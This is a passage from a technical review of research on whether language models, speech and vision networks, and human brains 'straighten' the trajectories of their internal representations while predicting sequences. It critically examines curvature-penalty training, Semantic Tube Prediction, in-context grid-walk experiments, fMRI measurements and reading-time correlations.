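King and colleagues explain the reversal by comparing the model's ranking of all possible next tokens before and after a nudge. In the middle layers the ranking stayed largely intact, so the nudges seemed to adjust the model's confidence without changing what it predicted. In the late layers, nudges along the path scrambled the ranking, so the researchers treat the negative correlation as a sign of general disruption.

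This explanation is reasonable, but the disruption must still have a cause. By the late layers, a hidden state largely determines the prediction, so the step between two tokens' states is partly a difference between two predictions. Adding part of that step would naturally reorder the candidate next tokens. The same directions could also carry content in the middle layers, in a form that affects the ranking less.

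A stable ranking isn't strong evidence against this. The comparison weights all of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary equally, so the ten most probable tokens could change places with almost no effect on the result. Comparing only the likely tokens would better test whether the nudges change the prediction.

### Training with a penalty on curvature

A nudge changes a model that has already learned to work with its usual paths. King and colleagues therefore also trained 12-layer GPT-2 models from random weights on 100 million tokens from books and Wikipedia, and added a term for curvature to the training loss:

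total loss = next-token loss + λ × average curvature at layers 7 and 8

The weight λ rose steadily from 0 to 0.01 during training. A second group of models trained with the sign of the added term reversed, which rewarded curvature. A third group trained without the term. Each group had three models with different random starting weights.

They chose layers 7 and 8 because paths in this model are usually straightest there. Applying the term at other layers consistently worsened the next-token loss on held-out text. At layers 7 and 8, the loss stayed about the same in all three groups, even though the paths in the middle layers became straighter or more bent as intended.

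The models with straighter paths had slightly lower entropy on all three sets of test text, and the models with more bent paths had higher entropy on two of them. King and colleagues call these effects small and suggest that the small models and limited training data may be why.

These entropy results come only from sentences whose paths were straighter than normal in the models with the penalty and more bent than normal in the models with the reward. King and colleagues chose these sentences to study cases where the added term had worked, but the selection could exaggerate the effect on entropy.

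Some of the entropy shift could come from how the sentences were selected. Even if the added term did nothing, the three kinds of model would differ a little in curvature by chance, and about one sentence in six would have them in the required order. If chance differences in curvature come with differences in entropy, as the correlation in ordinary text suggests they might, these sentences would also tend to show the expected entropy shift. The term did change the average curvature, so chance can't explain the selection entirely. But the entropy shift over all sentences would be a fairer measure of the term's effect. Applying the same selection to three ordinary models with different starting weights would show how much of the shift arises by chance.

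### Lower entropy at the same loss

Lower entropy means that a model is more confident, which is an improvement only if the confidence is justified. For example, "yes" might follow a certain opening 70% of the time and "no" the other 30%. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 60% is too cautious, with an entropy of 0.97 bits and an average loss of 0.91 bits. A model that gives it 80% is too confident. Its entropy is only 0.72 bits, but its loss is 0.92 bits, so it predicts no better than the first.

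If a model's probabilities are accurate, its average entropy equals its average loss. When entropy falls and the loss stays the same, the model has either become overconfident or corrected an earlier lack of confidence. King and colleagues instead suggest that the loss could stay the same because it depends mainly on the probability of the token that actually comes next, which leaves the model some freedom in how it spreads the remaining probability over other tokens. They leave open whether straighter paths make a model's confidence more accurate.

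Multiplying all of a model's token scores by a constant slightly above 1 before turning them into probabilities also makes the model more confident, without changing its paths. A useful comparison would be to scale the ordinary models' scores this way until their entropy matched that of the straighter models. If both then had the same loss, the curvature penalty would have improved prediction no more than rescaling did.

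King and colleagues interpret their results as support for the idea that models predict by straightening trajectories. The training experiment supports a weaker claim, that changing curvature during training slightly changes how confident a model is. If these models predicted mainly by extrapolating along straight paths, one might expect penalizing curvature to improve the loss, or rewarding it to worsen the loss. Neither happened, though the penalty may have been too weak to matter.

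### Straightness as a training goal in vision

Niu and colleagues had already made straightness the main goal of training in an image network. Their loss was the negative cosine of the angle between consecutive steps. On its own, this loss has useless solutions, such as giving every frame the same vector or sending every clip along the same line, so they added terms that force each coordinate to vary between inputs and discourage coordinates from carrying the same information. A language model trained with a curvature penalty has less need for such terms, because hidden states that ignored the input would greatly increase its next-token loss.

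The training clips were artificial, and some showed a handwritten digit that moved, rotated or changed size at a constant rate. After training, Niu and colleagues linearly extrapolated the next state from the previous two. As expected from the theory, they could read the digit's next position, size or orientation from the extrapolated state almost as accurately as they could read the current one from the current state. The extrapolation failed when a digit bounced off an edge or switched from growing to shrinking. Training on shuffled frames gave representations from which these properties were hard to read, so the benefit depended on frame order.

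The network also recognised noisy images better than one trained to give all frames of a clip similar vectors. This result shows that straight paths can be both learnable and useful, but the clips were designed to have steady underlying motion, and text does not necessarily change so steadily.

Straight paths can also help for reasons other than extrapolation. *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) added a curvature penalty to a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change in response to actions. A simple planner that used the model to reach goals then succeeded 20–60% more often when it fixed all its actions in advance. Straightening made the distance between two states a better guide to how many actions separate them, so the planner could measure its progress towards the goal more accurately. A language model that predicts the next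 token has no goal state, so it would not benefit in this way.

Wang and colleagues found that training on prediction alone straightened the paths somewhat. In *LeWorldModel*, the network trained without a smoothness term had straighter paths than a competing network trained with one, so a direct incentive is not always the most effective way to straighten a path.

### Semantic Tube Prediction

*Semantic Tube Prediction* (Huang, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) is the best-known attempt to exploit straight paths in language models. Its "geodesic hypothesis" is that the hidden states of error-free text follow geodesics, and that sideways deviations are noise. A geodesic is the straightest possible route across a curved surface, like a great circle on a globe, and over short distances it is almost a straight line.

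The idea comes from the principle of least action in physics, according to which a system moves between two states along a path that minimises a quantity called the action, or at least keeps it stationary. Huang and colleagues don't derive an action for text, so the physics is an analogy and the evidence for the hypothesis has to come from their results.

Their training loss takes three tokens at random positions s < r < t and compares the overall movement from s to r with that from r to t, using the hidden states h of the last layer:

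total loss = next-token loss + λ × [1 − cos(hₜ − hᵣ, hᵣ − hₛ)]

The added term is 0 if the three states lie in order on a straight line. The best λ was usually between 0.01 and 0.08. Huang and colleagues used the method for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a particular task. They report higher accuracy than with ordinary fine-tuning across six datasets, several model families and models with 1 to 8 billion weights.

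For their main result, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion weights to turn English descriptions into regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text. With the added term, training on one sixteenth of the examples gave the same accuracy as ordinary fine-tuning on all of them. The model went through the smaller dataset 16 times as often, so it needed fewer examples but no less computation. They present this as a violation of the scaling laws that relate a model's performance to its training data, but those laws mainly describe training from scratch on broad text, and this is a narrow task with artificial data.

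With ordinary fine-tuning, the added term was measured but not trained on, and its value was about 1.4. This is closer to the average of 1.5 (120°) expected for unrelated points than to the 1.0 (90°) expected for a random walk, although Huang and colleagues compare such a path to Brownian motion, which is a random walk. With λ at 0.08, the value fell to 0.6, an angle of about 66°. This is far straighter than anything found in an ordinary language model.

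This angle isn't directly comparable with the curvature in earlier experiments, because the three tokens can be far apart. Suppose each hidden state is the sum of a steady drift and scatter that is unrelated from one token to the next, and the squared drift per token is a tenth of the average squared size of the scatter. The angle between successive movements is then about 115° when each movement spans one token, but about 41° when each spans ten. The loss could therefore reward a slow drift through the text while the path still zigzags from token to token.

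Huang and colleagues also tried penalising the angles between neighbouring tokens, which is much closer to what King and colleagues did. This gave the lowest accuracy of the four kinds of added loss they compared, so the benefit of their method is weak evidence that straight steps from one token to the next help prediction.

**Why accuracy improved.** Adding the term raised accuracy but left the next-token loss about the same. Huang and colleagues think the term removes noise that the next-token loss misses. It could also work like other restrictions that stop a model from memorising a small dataset, which is more likely when training repeats the same examples many times. They compare the method with ordinary fine-tuning, an earlier method of their own and variants of the new one. Comparing it with a standard restriction such as dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during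 training, would help to show whether the gain comes from straightness.

### Paths that can be extrapolated without better answers

Two groups have since run Semantic Tube Prediction. Nguyen, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *ControlJEPA*, compared it with their own method, using the same datasets and published settings. Judging from their figures, Semantic Tube Prediction beat ordinary fine-tuning by roughly 4 percentage points on school mathematics problems and 6 on factual questions. This supports the original finding, although their own method did better still.

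Yuan (2026), in *Semantic Step Prediction*, a course project, tested whether straighter paths can really be extrapolated. He fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-weight mathematics model on worked solutions with a special marker between the reasoning steps. One version straightened the path through random tokens, as Huang and colleagues had done. Another straightened only the path through the hidden states at the markers. Yuan then extrapolated the state at each marker from the previous two:

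| Model | Angle at the markers | Extrapolation error | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | About 106° | 0.955 | 68.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | About 107° | 0.600 | 73.0% |
| Straightened through random tokens | About 72° | 0.226 | 66.9% |
| Straightened through the markers | About 10° | 0.006 | 73.0% |

The angles correspond to the average cosines, and the extrapolation error is the squared distance between the extrapolated and actual states, divided by the actual state's squared length. Straightening the path through the markers made this error a hundred times smaller than with ordinary fine-tuning, but the model solved the same number of problems. Straightness also did not distinguish correct reasoning steps from incorrect ones.

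Yuan's poor result for random tokens seems to contradict Huang and colleagues, but he gave the added term a weight of 1, while they used 0.16 or less. They found that accuracy can drop sharply when the weight is too high. Yuan also trained on competition problems and tested on easier ones, whereas Huang and colleagues fine-tuned and tested on the same kind of problem.

Perfectly straight paths in the last layer would seriously limit a model's predictions. A token's score depends linearly on the last hidden state, so along a straight line each score rises or falls at a constant rate. Each token can therefore have the highest score on only one unbroken stretch of the line. If the path kept moving forwards, a model that had ranked "the" first and then ranked another token first could never rank "the" first again in that sentence.

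Nguyen and colleagues prove that the closer the last layer's path is to a straight line, the less freely the predictions can vary, unless the model increases the scale of its scores. Their method therefore lets the path deviate somewhat from the line. When they restricted this deviation too tightly, accuracy fell from 86.8% to 28.7%.

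## How straightness changes as the model reads more context

A curvature penalty straightens a model's paths by changing its weights. The paths can also straighten while the weights stay fixed, as the model reads further into a prompt and picks up a pattern from it. Researchers call this adaptation in-context learning.

In a 2026 study, Hosseini and colleagues measured how straightness changes with context in Gemma-2-27B. More context straightened the trajectory in tasks where the model keeps predicting the next word of a running sequence. When the model had to answer questions after a few worked examples, the trajectory straightened in only some parts of the prompt. They conclude that a model switches between strategies to suit the task, and that only some of these strategies involve straightening.

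### Random walks on a grid of words

The main experiment used random walks on a 6 × 6 grid of words. Each step moved to the word directly above, below, left or right of the current one. The prompt listed only the words visited, so the model had to learn from the walk which words were neighbours. It read up to 1,024 tokens of this context, then a five-token test walk that had not occurred in it.

The task is a version of one that Park, Lee and colleagues introduced in *ICLR* (2025). They found that as Llama-3.1-8B reads such a walk, the average hidden states of the words come to form a rough map of the grid, with neighbouring words close together.

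Hosseini and colleagues measured the five angles along a path of seven tokens, made up of the test walk and the two tokens before it. In layers 15 to 25, the path was straighter after 1,024 tokens of context than after 64, by 0.75 standard deviations. The two groups still overlap a lot. If straightness is roughly bell-shaped in both, a randomly chosen walk from the long-context group is straighter than one from the short-context group about 70% of the time.

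The seven points also spread over fewer directions. Their effective dimensionality fell by 1.37 standard deviations and their elongation rose by 0.93. Both effects are larger than the effect on the angle, but neither measure depends on the order of the tokens.

### What the correlation of 0.99 rests on

In the study, straightening had a correlation of 0.99 with the scores that the model gives to valid next words. The strength of this evidence depends on how many data points were used to calculate the correlation.

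The 0.99 correlation between straightness and the scores is almost certainly calculated from averages, one for each context length. If the lengths double from 64 up to 1,024 tokens, there are five averages. The reported test statistics imply about 200 test walks per context length, but a correlation this high across individual walks is very unlikely. With an effect of 0.75 standard deviations, the difference between short and long contexts accounts for only about 12% of the variation in straightness. The rest is between walks with equally long contexts, and the scores would have to track nearly all of it to reach 0.99.

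Straightness and correct predictions both rise with context, so their averages at five context lengths will correlate strongly whatever the reason. For comparison, the numbers 1 to 5 have a correlation of 0.98 with their own squares. The result therefore shows that the two grow over about the same range of context, but not that the model predicts best on the walks with the straightest paths. Correlating the two across the 200 walks at a single context length would test that.

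### A map straightens the path without helping extrapolation

Straight paths are supposed to help a model extrapolate, but a random walk has no direction to extrapolate. Away from the edges of the grid, the next step is equally likely to go in any of the four directions, regardless of the previous step, so a model that knows the current word and its neighbours can make the best possible prediction.

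Learning the grid can still straighten the path. Suppose first that the hidden states are unrelated points, one per word. A random walk on this grid steps straight back to the previous word 30% of the time, which is a 180° turn. Its other turns average 120°, so the overall average is 138°. Now suppose the hidden states form a perfect flat map of the grid. Continuing in the same direction is then a 0° turn, going round a corner is 90° and stepping back is still 180°. The average over the whole grid is 97°. The path is 41° straighter, but repeating the last step still predicts the next state less accurately than assuming no change.

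Gemma's hidden states are far from a perfect map, so the real effect should be much smaller. Hosseini and colleagues also plot the words at layers 2, 22 and 44, and the arrangement looks most like the grid at layer 44. This fits the explanation poorly, because the path is straightest well before that layer. However, the plots show only the two main directions, while the angles depend on all directions.

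### Copying neighbours

The map may be a by-product of copying. Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, argues that Llama-3.1-8B solves the grid task with a well-known mechanism called an induction circuit, which combines two kinds of attention head (the parallel units in a layer's attention part). Previous-token heads add information about the preceding token to each hidden state. Induction heads use that information to find where the current word occurred before and retrieve the word that came next. In a walk, that word is always a neighbour of the current one, so copying it gives a valid answer.

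Disabling the 32 strongest induction heads cut the total probability on valid next words from about 90% to 40%, while disabling 32 random heads left it at about 85%. Arditi then took 16 random vectors, one for each word on a 4 × 4 grid, and added to each the average of its neighbours' vectors. This single step was enough to make the arrangement of the vectors reflect the grid.

It is also enough to straighten the path. On a large grid, the curvature formula gives the same toy model an angle of 102° where the walk goes straight on and 104° where it turns a corner, compared with 120° for both with the original random vectors. The angle stays at 180° where the walk steps straight back.

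If something like this happens in Gemma, it could explain why straightness and correct predictions increase together, without any extrapolation by the model. The 6 × 6 grid has 120 possible steps, counting each direction separately. A walk of 64 tokens can cover at most 63 of them, but one of 1,024 tokens will usually cover nearly all. With more context, the induction heads have more neighbours to retrieve, and adding these to the hidden state would both straighten the path and raise those words' scores.

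This is a conjecture, and one of Arditi's results counts against it. Disabling the induction heads left the map of average hidden states intact, but disabling the previous-token heads destroyed it. Arditi acknowledges that previous-token heads don't easily explain a change that takes hundreds of tokens, since they work from the start of a prompt. Measuring curvature with each kind of head disabled would show which of them straightens the path.

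The map also seems to have at least some effect on the model's predictions. Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, removed the three directions that held most of the map from Llama's hidden states. The probability Llama gave to valid next words fell from 89% to 70%, while removing three random directions had no effect. But these directions also help the model tell the words apart, so removing them could disrupt copying as well.

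### Word pairs that never occurred

Hosseini and colleagues tried to rule out memorised word pairs by using a hidden 4 × 4 grid. A walk moved from place to place on the grid, and each place it visited produced one of its own four words at random. The model saw only the words, so it could learn the grid's structure only from their order.

The path was 1.16 standard deviations straighter after 2,048 tokens of context than after 64. The model had also learned to give higher scores to words from neighbouring places than to other words, an increase of 2.7 standard deviations. In a control with repeated sequences, two repeats gave the same scores as one (d = 0.0), so repetition alone doesn't explain the gain in scores.

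In a further test, the researchers kept some pairs of words from neighbouring places out of the context and put those pairs in the test walks. The model still gave higher scores to the right words. The effect compared with a short context was 2.2 standard deviations, though the scores remained 0.78 below those for pairs that could occur in the context. The path was also straighter, but by only 0.6.

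Copying exact pairs can't produce these predictions, but *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that induction circuits can also give some probability to pairs that have never occurred, much as older statistical language models did. Falling back on overall word frequencies wouldn't be enough here, because it would raise the scores of neighbours and other words alike. The model must also treat words from the same place as interchangeable. If "rain" and "lamp" share a place and "fish" often comes after "lamp", then "fish" is a good guess after "rain". This involves learning hidden structure, but it doesn't require a map of the whole lattice.

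The gain in straightness for the missing pairs is harder to interpret. If these test walks are measured over seven tokens like the others, a single new pair affects at most two of the five angles, so the familiar pairs could account for much of the 0.6 unless most of the pairs in a test walk were new.

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (*Belief or Circuitry?*, 2026) also find signs of both copying and learned structure in Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the model walks on a grid or on a ring of the same 16 words, then replaced the last hidden state in one prompt with its counterpart from the other. In the late layers, this transferred the preference for the other graph's neighbours, including neighbours that had never followed the current word in the receiving prompt. But moving a late hidden state may simply move the answer with it. In a gentler test, they added the average difference between grid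 and ring states to the states in the ring prompts. This recovered about 45% of the preference, but had much less effect on the preference for unseen neighbours.

### Questions, templates and answers

For tasks with worked examples, Hosseini and colleagues divided each example into a question, a fixed template and an answer. In the country and capital task, the question is "Q: Latvia", the template is a line break followed by "A:", and the answer is "Riga". They followed each part through eight examples and a final test, using only prompts where the model answered the test correctly.

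They also used a set of riddles with multiple-choice answers, and compared the first riddle in a prompt with the same kind of riddle after eight examples:

| Task | Part of the example | Change with more examples | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country and capital | Question | Less straight after the first example, then little change | 2.18 |
| Country and capital | Template | Steadily straighter | Not given |
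| Country and capital | Answer | No reliable change | Not given |
| Riddles | Question | No reliable change | 0.18 |
| Riddles | List of choices | Straighter | 1.8 |
| Riddles | Answer | Less straight | 1.0 |

Tasks such as counting the colours in a list of animals gave much the same pattern as matching countries with capitals. But when the task was to choose the last of five words, the trajectories for both the template and the answer curved more at first, then straightened again with further examples.

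Hosseini and colleagues interpret the unchanged straightness of the answers as a sign that models use a different mechanism to turn a question into an answer than to continue a sequence. The result counts against the idea that predictable text always follows a straighter path. After eight examples, a model that gets the capital right usually assigns the answer a high probability, yet the path through the answer is no straighter than in the first example.

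### The answer comes from the token before it

The model produces "Riga" from the hidden state of the colon before it, which is part of the template, and the template does straighten. The model computes the hidden state of "Riga" only once the answer is in the text, and uses it to predict what follows. An unchanged path through a one-token answer therefore gives little evidence about how the model found that answer.

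The colon also stood out in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025). Li, Campbell and colleagues copied the colon's hidden state from a prompt with examples into a prompt with none. With only this vector replaced, Gemma 3 models could often perform the task. For 12 of 14 simple tasks, this worked better the more examples the original prompt contained. The hidden states of other format tokens mostly didn't have this effect, although a simple classifier could identify the task from them.

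If the colon in Gemma 2 works similarly, the template does more than format the examples. The template's growing straightness could come from exact repetition, from information about the task building up at the colon, or from both. Varying the template's wording between examples would help tell these explanations apart, because it would remove the exact repetition while keeping the task the same.

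Repetition alone doesn't predict the riddle results. The riddle answers have the form "Answer: (E)", in which everything but the letter repeats exactly, yet they became less straight. The answers about countries didn't change in straightness, while those in the last-of-five task stayed the same at first and then became less straight. A single separate mechanism for answers would have to explain all three patterns.

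**Curvature is hard to measure on very short answers.** An angle needs three tokens, so any angle that includes a single-token answer also includes two tokens from outside it, and the measured curvature partly reflects the template or the next example. Having so few angles also makes the measurement noisy. The reported statistics imply about 94 prompts per condition for countries and capitals, which is enough to detect a change close in size to the question's, but a small change could go unnoticed. Tasks with answers of ten or more tokens would give a fairer test, and would also include hidden states from which the model produces the rest of the answer.

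Straightness may drop after the first question because of the prompt's opening token. The first question starts the prompt, so its average may include the low angle that follows the first token's oversized hidden state. Later questions don't include this angle, which strongly affects the average in a stretch as short as "Q: Latvia". This would explain why straightness in the country and capital task falls suddenly after one example and then changes little. It would also explain why straightness hardly changed for the riddles' questions, which are much longer. Putting unrelated text before the first example would show whether the opening token is responsible.

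Hosseini and colleagues instead suggest that once the model recognises the task, it stops treating the question as a continuation of what came before. This is plausible, since the earlier examples don't indicate which country comes next. But the grid walks are just as random in direction, and their paths still straightened.

### Results from other models

No published study seems to have repeated these straightness measurements in another family of models, and Hosseini and colleagues did no experiments that change the geometry directly. It is also unclear which version of Gemma-2-27B they used, because their main text describes the base version but a caption in the supplement names the version trained to follow instructions.

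The map of the grid has held up better. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, found it in three sizes of Gemma 3 and in OLMo-2-13B, on square grids and on lines of words. But the models had trouble using the map when the walk was in the user's message, and often failed to name a valid neighbour as the next word in their reply. They did so reliably when the walk was part of their own reply and they only had to continue it, although the map was about equally good in both cases.

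Lepori and colleagues then gave the models examples of a rule, such as moving two places down the grid, and asked them to apply it to a new word. The best accuracy on the 4 × 4 grid was about 40%. Some models scored above 75% when the prompt gave the coordinates of every word, so these models were able to learn the rule. The hidden states of the words in the examples also matched the grid less well than the hidden states of the words in the walk.

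A model can solve ordinary one-step next-word prediction by copying a neighbour from the walk, so a two-step rule is a better test of the map. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) uses a two-step rule for this reason on five kinds of grid. Curvature has only been measured on one-step walks. If straighter paths come from a map that the model can use, the model should also apply the two-step rule correctly on the prompts with the straightest walks.

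Over a whole conversation, success may be associated with a wider spread of hidden states. *Geometry of Divergence* compares six combinations, using one hidden state per turn, and reports that in all six the spread grew more, or shrank less, in conversations that ended in a correct result. On the grid, better predictions came with a lower effective dimensionality. The two results are compatible, because a path can cover more distance while staying close to one line, but they are a reason not to treat a narrower set of hidden states as a general sign of success.

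## Tests in human reading and brain recordings

The evidence on language so far comes from models, but if straightening is a general way of predicting sequences, it should also appear in people as they listen or read. Only one group has looked for it in the brain. Other researchers have compared the paths inside a language model with how long people take to read the same words.

### Brain scans of people listening to stories

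In a conference abstract, *Temporal Straightening as a Predictive Mechanism in Human Language Processing*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2025) analysed functional MRI (fMRI) scans of two people who heard the same ten-minute story ten times. fMRI measures the changes in blood flow and oxygen that follow neural activity, in thousands of small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. The curvature of a region's path could be calculated by treating each voxel as a coordinate and measuring the angles between steps from scan to scan. But noise differs from one scan to the next, so it acts like a series of unrelated points and pulls the angle towards 120°.

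The team therefore estimated how slowly each region's response changes. They used a simple model in which the response y at each scan is a fraction φ of the previous response plus something random:

yₜ = φyₜ₋₁ + εₜ

Each response is almost unrelated to the last when φ is near 0, and the response changes slowly when φ is near 1. In simulations, higher φ gave straighter paths. In both listeners, φ was lower in the auditory cortex, where the cortex first processes sound, than in three regions further along: a premotor area, the precuneus and the prefrontal cortex. According to the abstract, φ is an indirect proxy for straightness.

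The full paper, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *The human language processing system straightens natural speech*, adds a formula that converts φ to an angle:

θ = arccos((φ − 1) / 2)

The expected angle between consecutive steps follows from the same reasoning that gives 120° for random points. If the responses have variance S and neighbouring scans have correlation φ, the covariance is φS between neighbouring scans and φ²S between scans two apart. The dot product of two consecutive steps then averages −(1 − φ)²S, and their squared length averages 2(1 − φ)S. Dividing the first by the second gives a cosine of −(1 − φ)/2. The angle is 120° when φ is 0 and approaches 90° as φ approaches 1.

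Xu and colleagues analyzed 17 datasets from nine listeners, who each heard up to three stories. The inferred angle was a median of 3.3° lower in the prefrontal cortex than in the auditory cortex. Angles computed directly from the voxels showed no such difference (a median of 0.2°). To check that noisier regions weren't causing the result, they sorted the voxels into three groups by signal quality. The inferred angle fell along the hierarchy in every group.

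### What the conversion to degrees assumes

This brain test measures how slowly responses change. Inferring straightness from slowness requires assuming that the responses follow the simple model. In that model, the best prediction of the next response is φ times the current one, and extrapolating from the path's earlier direction doesn't improve it.

In one listener, the inferred angle was 96.5° in the auditory cortex and 92.7° in the prefrontal cortex, which correspond to φ of about 0.78 and 0.91. Under the model, the share of variance that can't be predicted from the previous scan is 40% in the auditory cortex and 18% in the prefrontal cortex. The prefrontal response is easier to predict because it changes slowly. Predicting that it will repeat its last step would still miss by about 1.45 step lengths, which is worse than predicting no change. No positive value of φ gives an angle below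 90°, so the method could not detect a path that keeps moving forwards even if the brain followed one.

Neuroscientists already knew that higher language regions respond to speech over longer timescales than the auditory cortex. The new result expresses this gradient as angles, and it is separate evidence for straightening only if the paths are straighter than slow responses alone would make them. Blood flow responds to neural activity over several seconds, while the scans are two seconds apart, so neighbouring scans look alike even when neural activity changes between them. If the timing of this response differs between regions, it could also contribute to the gradient.

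### The same stories in a speech model

Xu and colleagues also ran the recordings through WavLM, a speech model from Microsoft. A model's activations have no measurement noise, so they could compute the angles directly. Curvature fell by roughly 40° across the layers of the trained network but did not fall in an untrained copy. The formula based on φ gave a smaller drop than the direct angles, so WavLM straightens speech more than slowness alone would explain. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that 3.3° may underestimate the effect in the brain, if the formula has the same error there.

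They then altered the recordings. Speech played backwards straightened less than normal speech in the middle layers. Scrambled speech, which keeps the mix of frequencies but not their timing, straightened much less, and white noise least of all.

Backwards speech is the most informative of these controls. Reversing a finished path doesn't change its angles, so a network that treated the past and the future alike would straighten forward and backward speech equally. WavLM doesn't straighten them equally, which means it has learned something about the order in which speech unfolds. However, it was trained to fill in masked stretches of audio using the sound on both sides, so, like BERT, it straightens paths without having been trained to predict the future from the past alone.

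*Exploring Similarity between Neural and LLM Trajectories in Language Processing* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares electrical brain recordings with language models. The path it traces through each model runs from layer to layer, so the paper doesn't test sentence straightening, though its title may suggest that it does.

### Do people slow down when the path turns?

Barenholtz tested whether human reading times correlate with a model's extrapolation error, usually computed from the three preceding words. If readers follow the direction a text is heading, they should slow down at words with a large error, even when those words are not surprising.

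The main data come from Natural Stories, a set of ten narratives with about 10,000 words. Readers pressed a button to see each word, and 181 of them produced about 845,000 usable reading times. Barenholtz divided the words into thirds by surprisal and by extrapolation error in layer 6 of the 12-layer GPT-2. Words with high surprisal and low extrapolation error took about 4% longer to read than words that were low on both, while words with low surprisal and high extrapolation error took 0.8% longer. For a word that normally takes 300 milliseconds, these delays are about 12 and 2 milliseconds.

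He also tested whether extrapolation error improves a statistical model of reading times that already includes surprisal, word length, word frequency, position and the previous reading time. He scored the improvement with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a better fit and deducts two points for each added predictor:

| Reading data | Language model | Gain from adding extrapolation error (AIC points) |
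|---|---|---|
| Natural Stories | GPT-2, 117 million weights | 2.5 |
| Natural Stories, 100 readers | Pythia, 160 million weights | 67.0 |
| Natural Stories, 100 readers | Pythia, 410 million weights | 13.3 |
| Misleading sentences | GPT-2, 117 million weights | 10.7 |
| Misleading sentences | GPT-2, 345 million weights | 1.6 |
| Misleading sentences | GPT-2, 774 million weights | 13.1 |

A gain of 2.5 points from hundreds of thousands of reading times is very small. The addition would fail under the Bayesian information criterion, a stricter score that deducts about 14 points per predictor for a dataset of this size. The Pythia results are stronger, but two models of similar size give gains of 2.5 and 67 on the same stories, so the effect depends heavily on the model.

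The misleading sentences come in 24 sets, all of the type "The horse raced past the barn fell", with reading times from more than 2,000 people. The gain shrinks when the analysis allows some sentences to be harder than others for unknown reasons. Barenholtz acknowledges that 24 sets are too few to separate the two explanations and therefore relies on Natural Stories.

The effect might also come from the difficulty of earlier words or the type of the current word, rather than from direction. Most of the variation in extrapolation error can come from the three preceding words, and people often slow down one or two words after a difficult one. The controls include the previous reading time but not the surprisal or frequency of earlier words. Many of the unsurprising words with a large error were connectives such as "and", "as" and "that", which begin a new part of the sentence. If connectives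 occupy their own region of the model's representation space, they will lie off the extrapolated line whatever the path's direction.

Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, apply stricter checks to a different measure. For each word, they find the depth in the network at which most of the change in its surprisal occurs. This measure tracks change across layers, so it doesn't test sentence straightening, but the same controls would apply there. Riccio and Maturo include the surprisal of the two preceding words, test on text left out of the fitting, shuffle the order of the layers, and repeat the analysis with untrained networks, which showed no gain.

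Barenholtz reports no control using an untrained network. Another control would be to extrapolate from the three preceding states in shuffled order, which would keep their positions but destroy their direction. If the shuffled version predicted reading times just as well, direction would not explain why the extrapolation predicts them.

### Direction hardly lasts beyond one word

Barenholtz doesn't claim that the model itself extrapolates. He measured how well the direction of the line through three words matches later steps, using the cosine without its sign, so that 1 means parallel and 0 means at right angles. The last row of the table gives the values for unrelated points, the first of which is high only because the line and the first step share a point:

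| | Step to the next word | One step later | Two steps later | Three steps later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 6 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Unrelated points, 768 dimensions | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

At layer 6, which Barenholtz treats as the layer that best predicts reading, the match almost vanishes after one step. He concludes that the model computes each word afresh from the full context, and that the trajectory in its representations is a by-product of learning from human text, since people plan what they say a few words at a time.

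The case against persistence at layer 6 is even stronger than he suggests, because the first value of 0.44 is no higher than it would be for unrelated points. The later values of 0.08 don't require persistence either, since random steps would produce them if the hidden states varied mainly along about 100 of the 768 dimensions.

The apparent exception at layer 12 may not reflect momentum, because its values hardly change with distance. Random steps would give 0.50 in three dimensions and 0.64 in two, so a few dominant coordinates could account for layer 12's 0.54. The measure ignores the cosine's sign, so a path that jumps back and forth along one axis scores as highly as one that keeps going in the same direction. Reporting the sign would distinguish the two.

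The choice of layer 6 is also open to question. For the misleading sentences, the final layer with a five-word window improved the fit by 56.4 points, compared with 10.7 for layer 6 with a three-word window. The measurements suggest that simple extrapolation is unlikely to work well for GPT-2 at layer 6, but they only describe the path, and showing that the model doesn't use the path's earlier direction would require an intervention.

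### The end of a sentence

He and colleagues used the same stories to compare human reading with the last layer of Qwen3-4B. They aligned both with the ends of sentences but did not use curvature to predict reading times, so the study shows two patterns side by side, one in people and one in a model:

| | Just before the last word | Last word of the sentence | First word of the next sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
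| Human reading time | Rising | Longest | Drops |
| Curvature | Rising | Lowest | Recovers |
| Surprisal | Rising | Still rising | Highest |

The path is thus straightest where people read most slowly, and just before the word that is hardest for the model to predict. This seems to contradict the idea that straight paths go with easy prediction, but the slow reading need not reflect a failed prediction, because people pause at the end of a sentence to put its parts together.

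The angle at a word includes the step to the next word, so the low angle at the end of a sentence can't be measured until the next sentence has begun. When the model predicts the first word of the new sentence, the latest complete angle is the one at the second-to-last word of the old sentence, where curvature is rising. This is consistent with King and colleagues' finding that trajectories bend sharply before uncertain predictions in the middle layers of other models.

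A long step into the new sentence could also produce the low angle without any continuity. If the hidden states were unrelated points, but the first word of a sentence typically lay 1.7 times as far from the centre as other words, the angle at the word before it would average 111° instead of 120°. He and colleagues found that the hidden state changes most at the first word of a sentence, although their measure of change ignores length. Reporting the lengths of the steps would test this explanation.

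**Averages over whole sentences.** When a model processes a sentence on its own, the last word has no angle, because that angle depends on the first word of the next sentence. The sentence's average therefore includes the rise before the end but not the drop at the last word, while an average over a longer passage includes both. For example, a hypothetical ten-word sentence with seven angles of 110° and one of 118° at the second-to-last word has an average of 111°. If the same sentence appears in a story and the angle at its last word is 90°, the average over the nine angles falls to 108.7°. That difference is almost a quarter of the 10° drop in GPT-2 XL, and it would be larger for shorter sentences.

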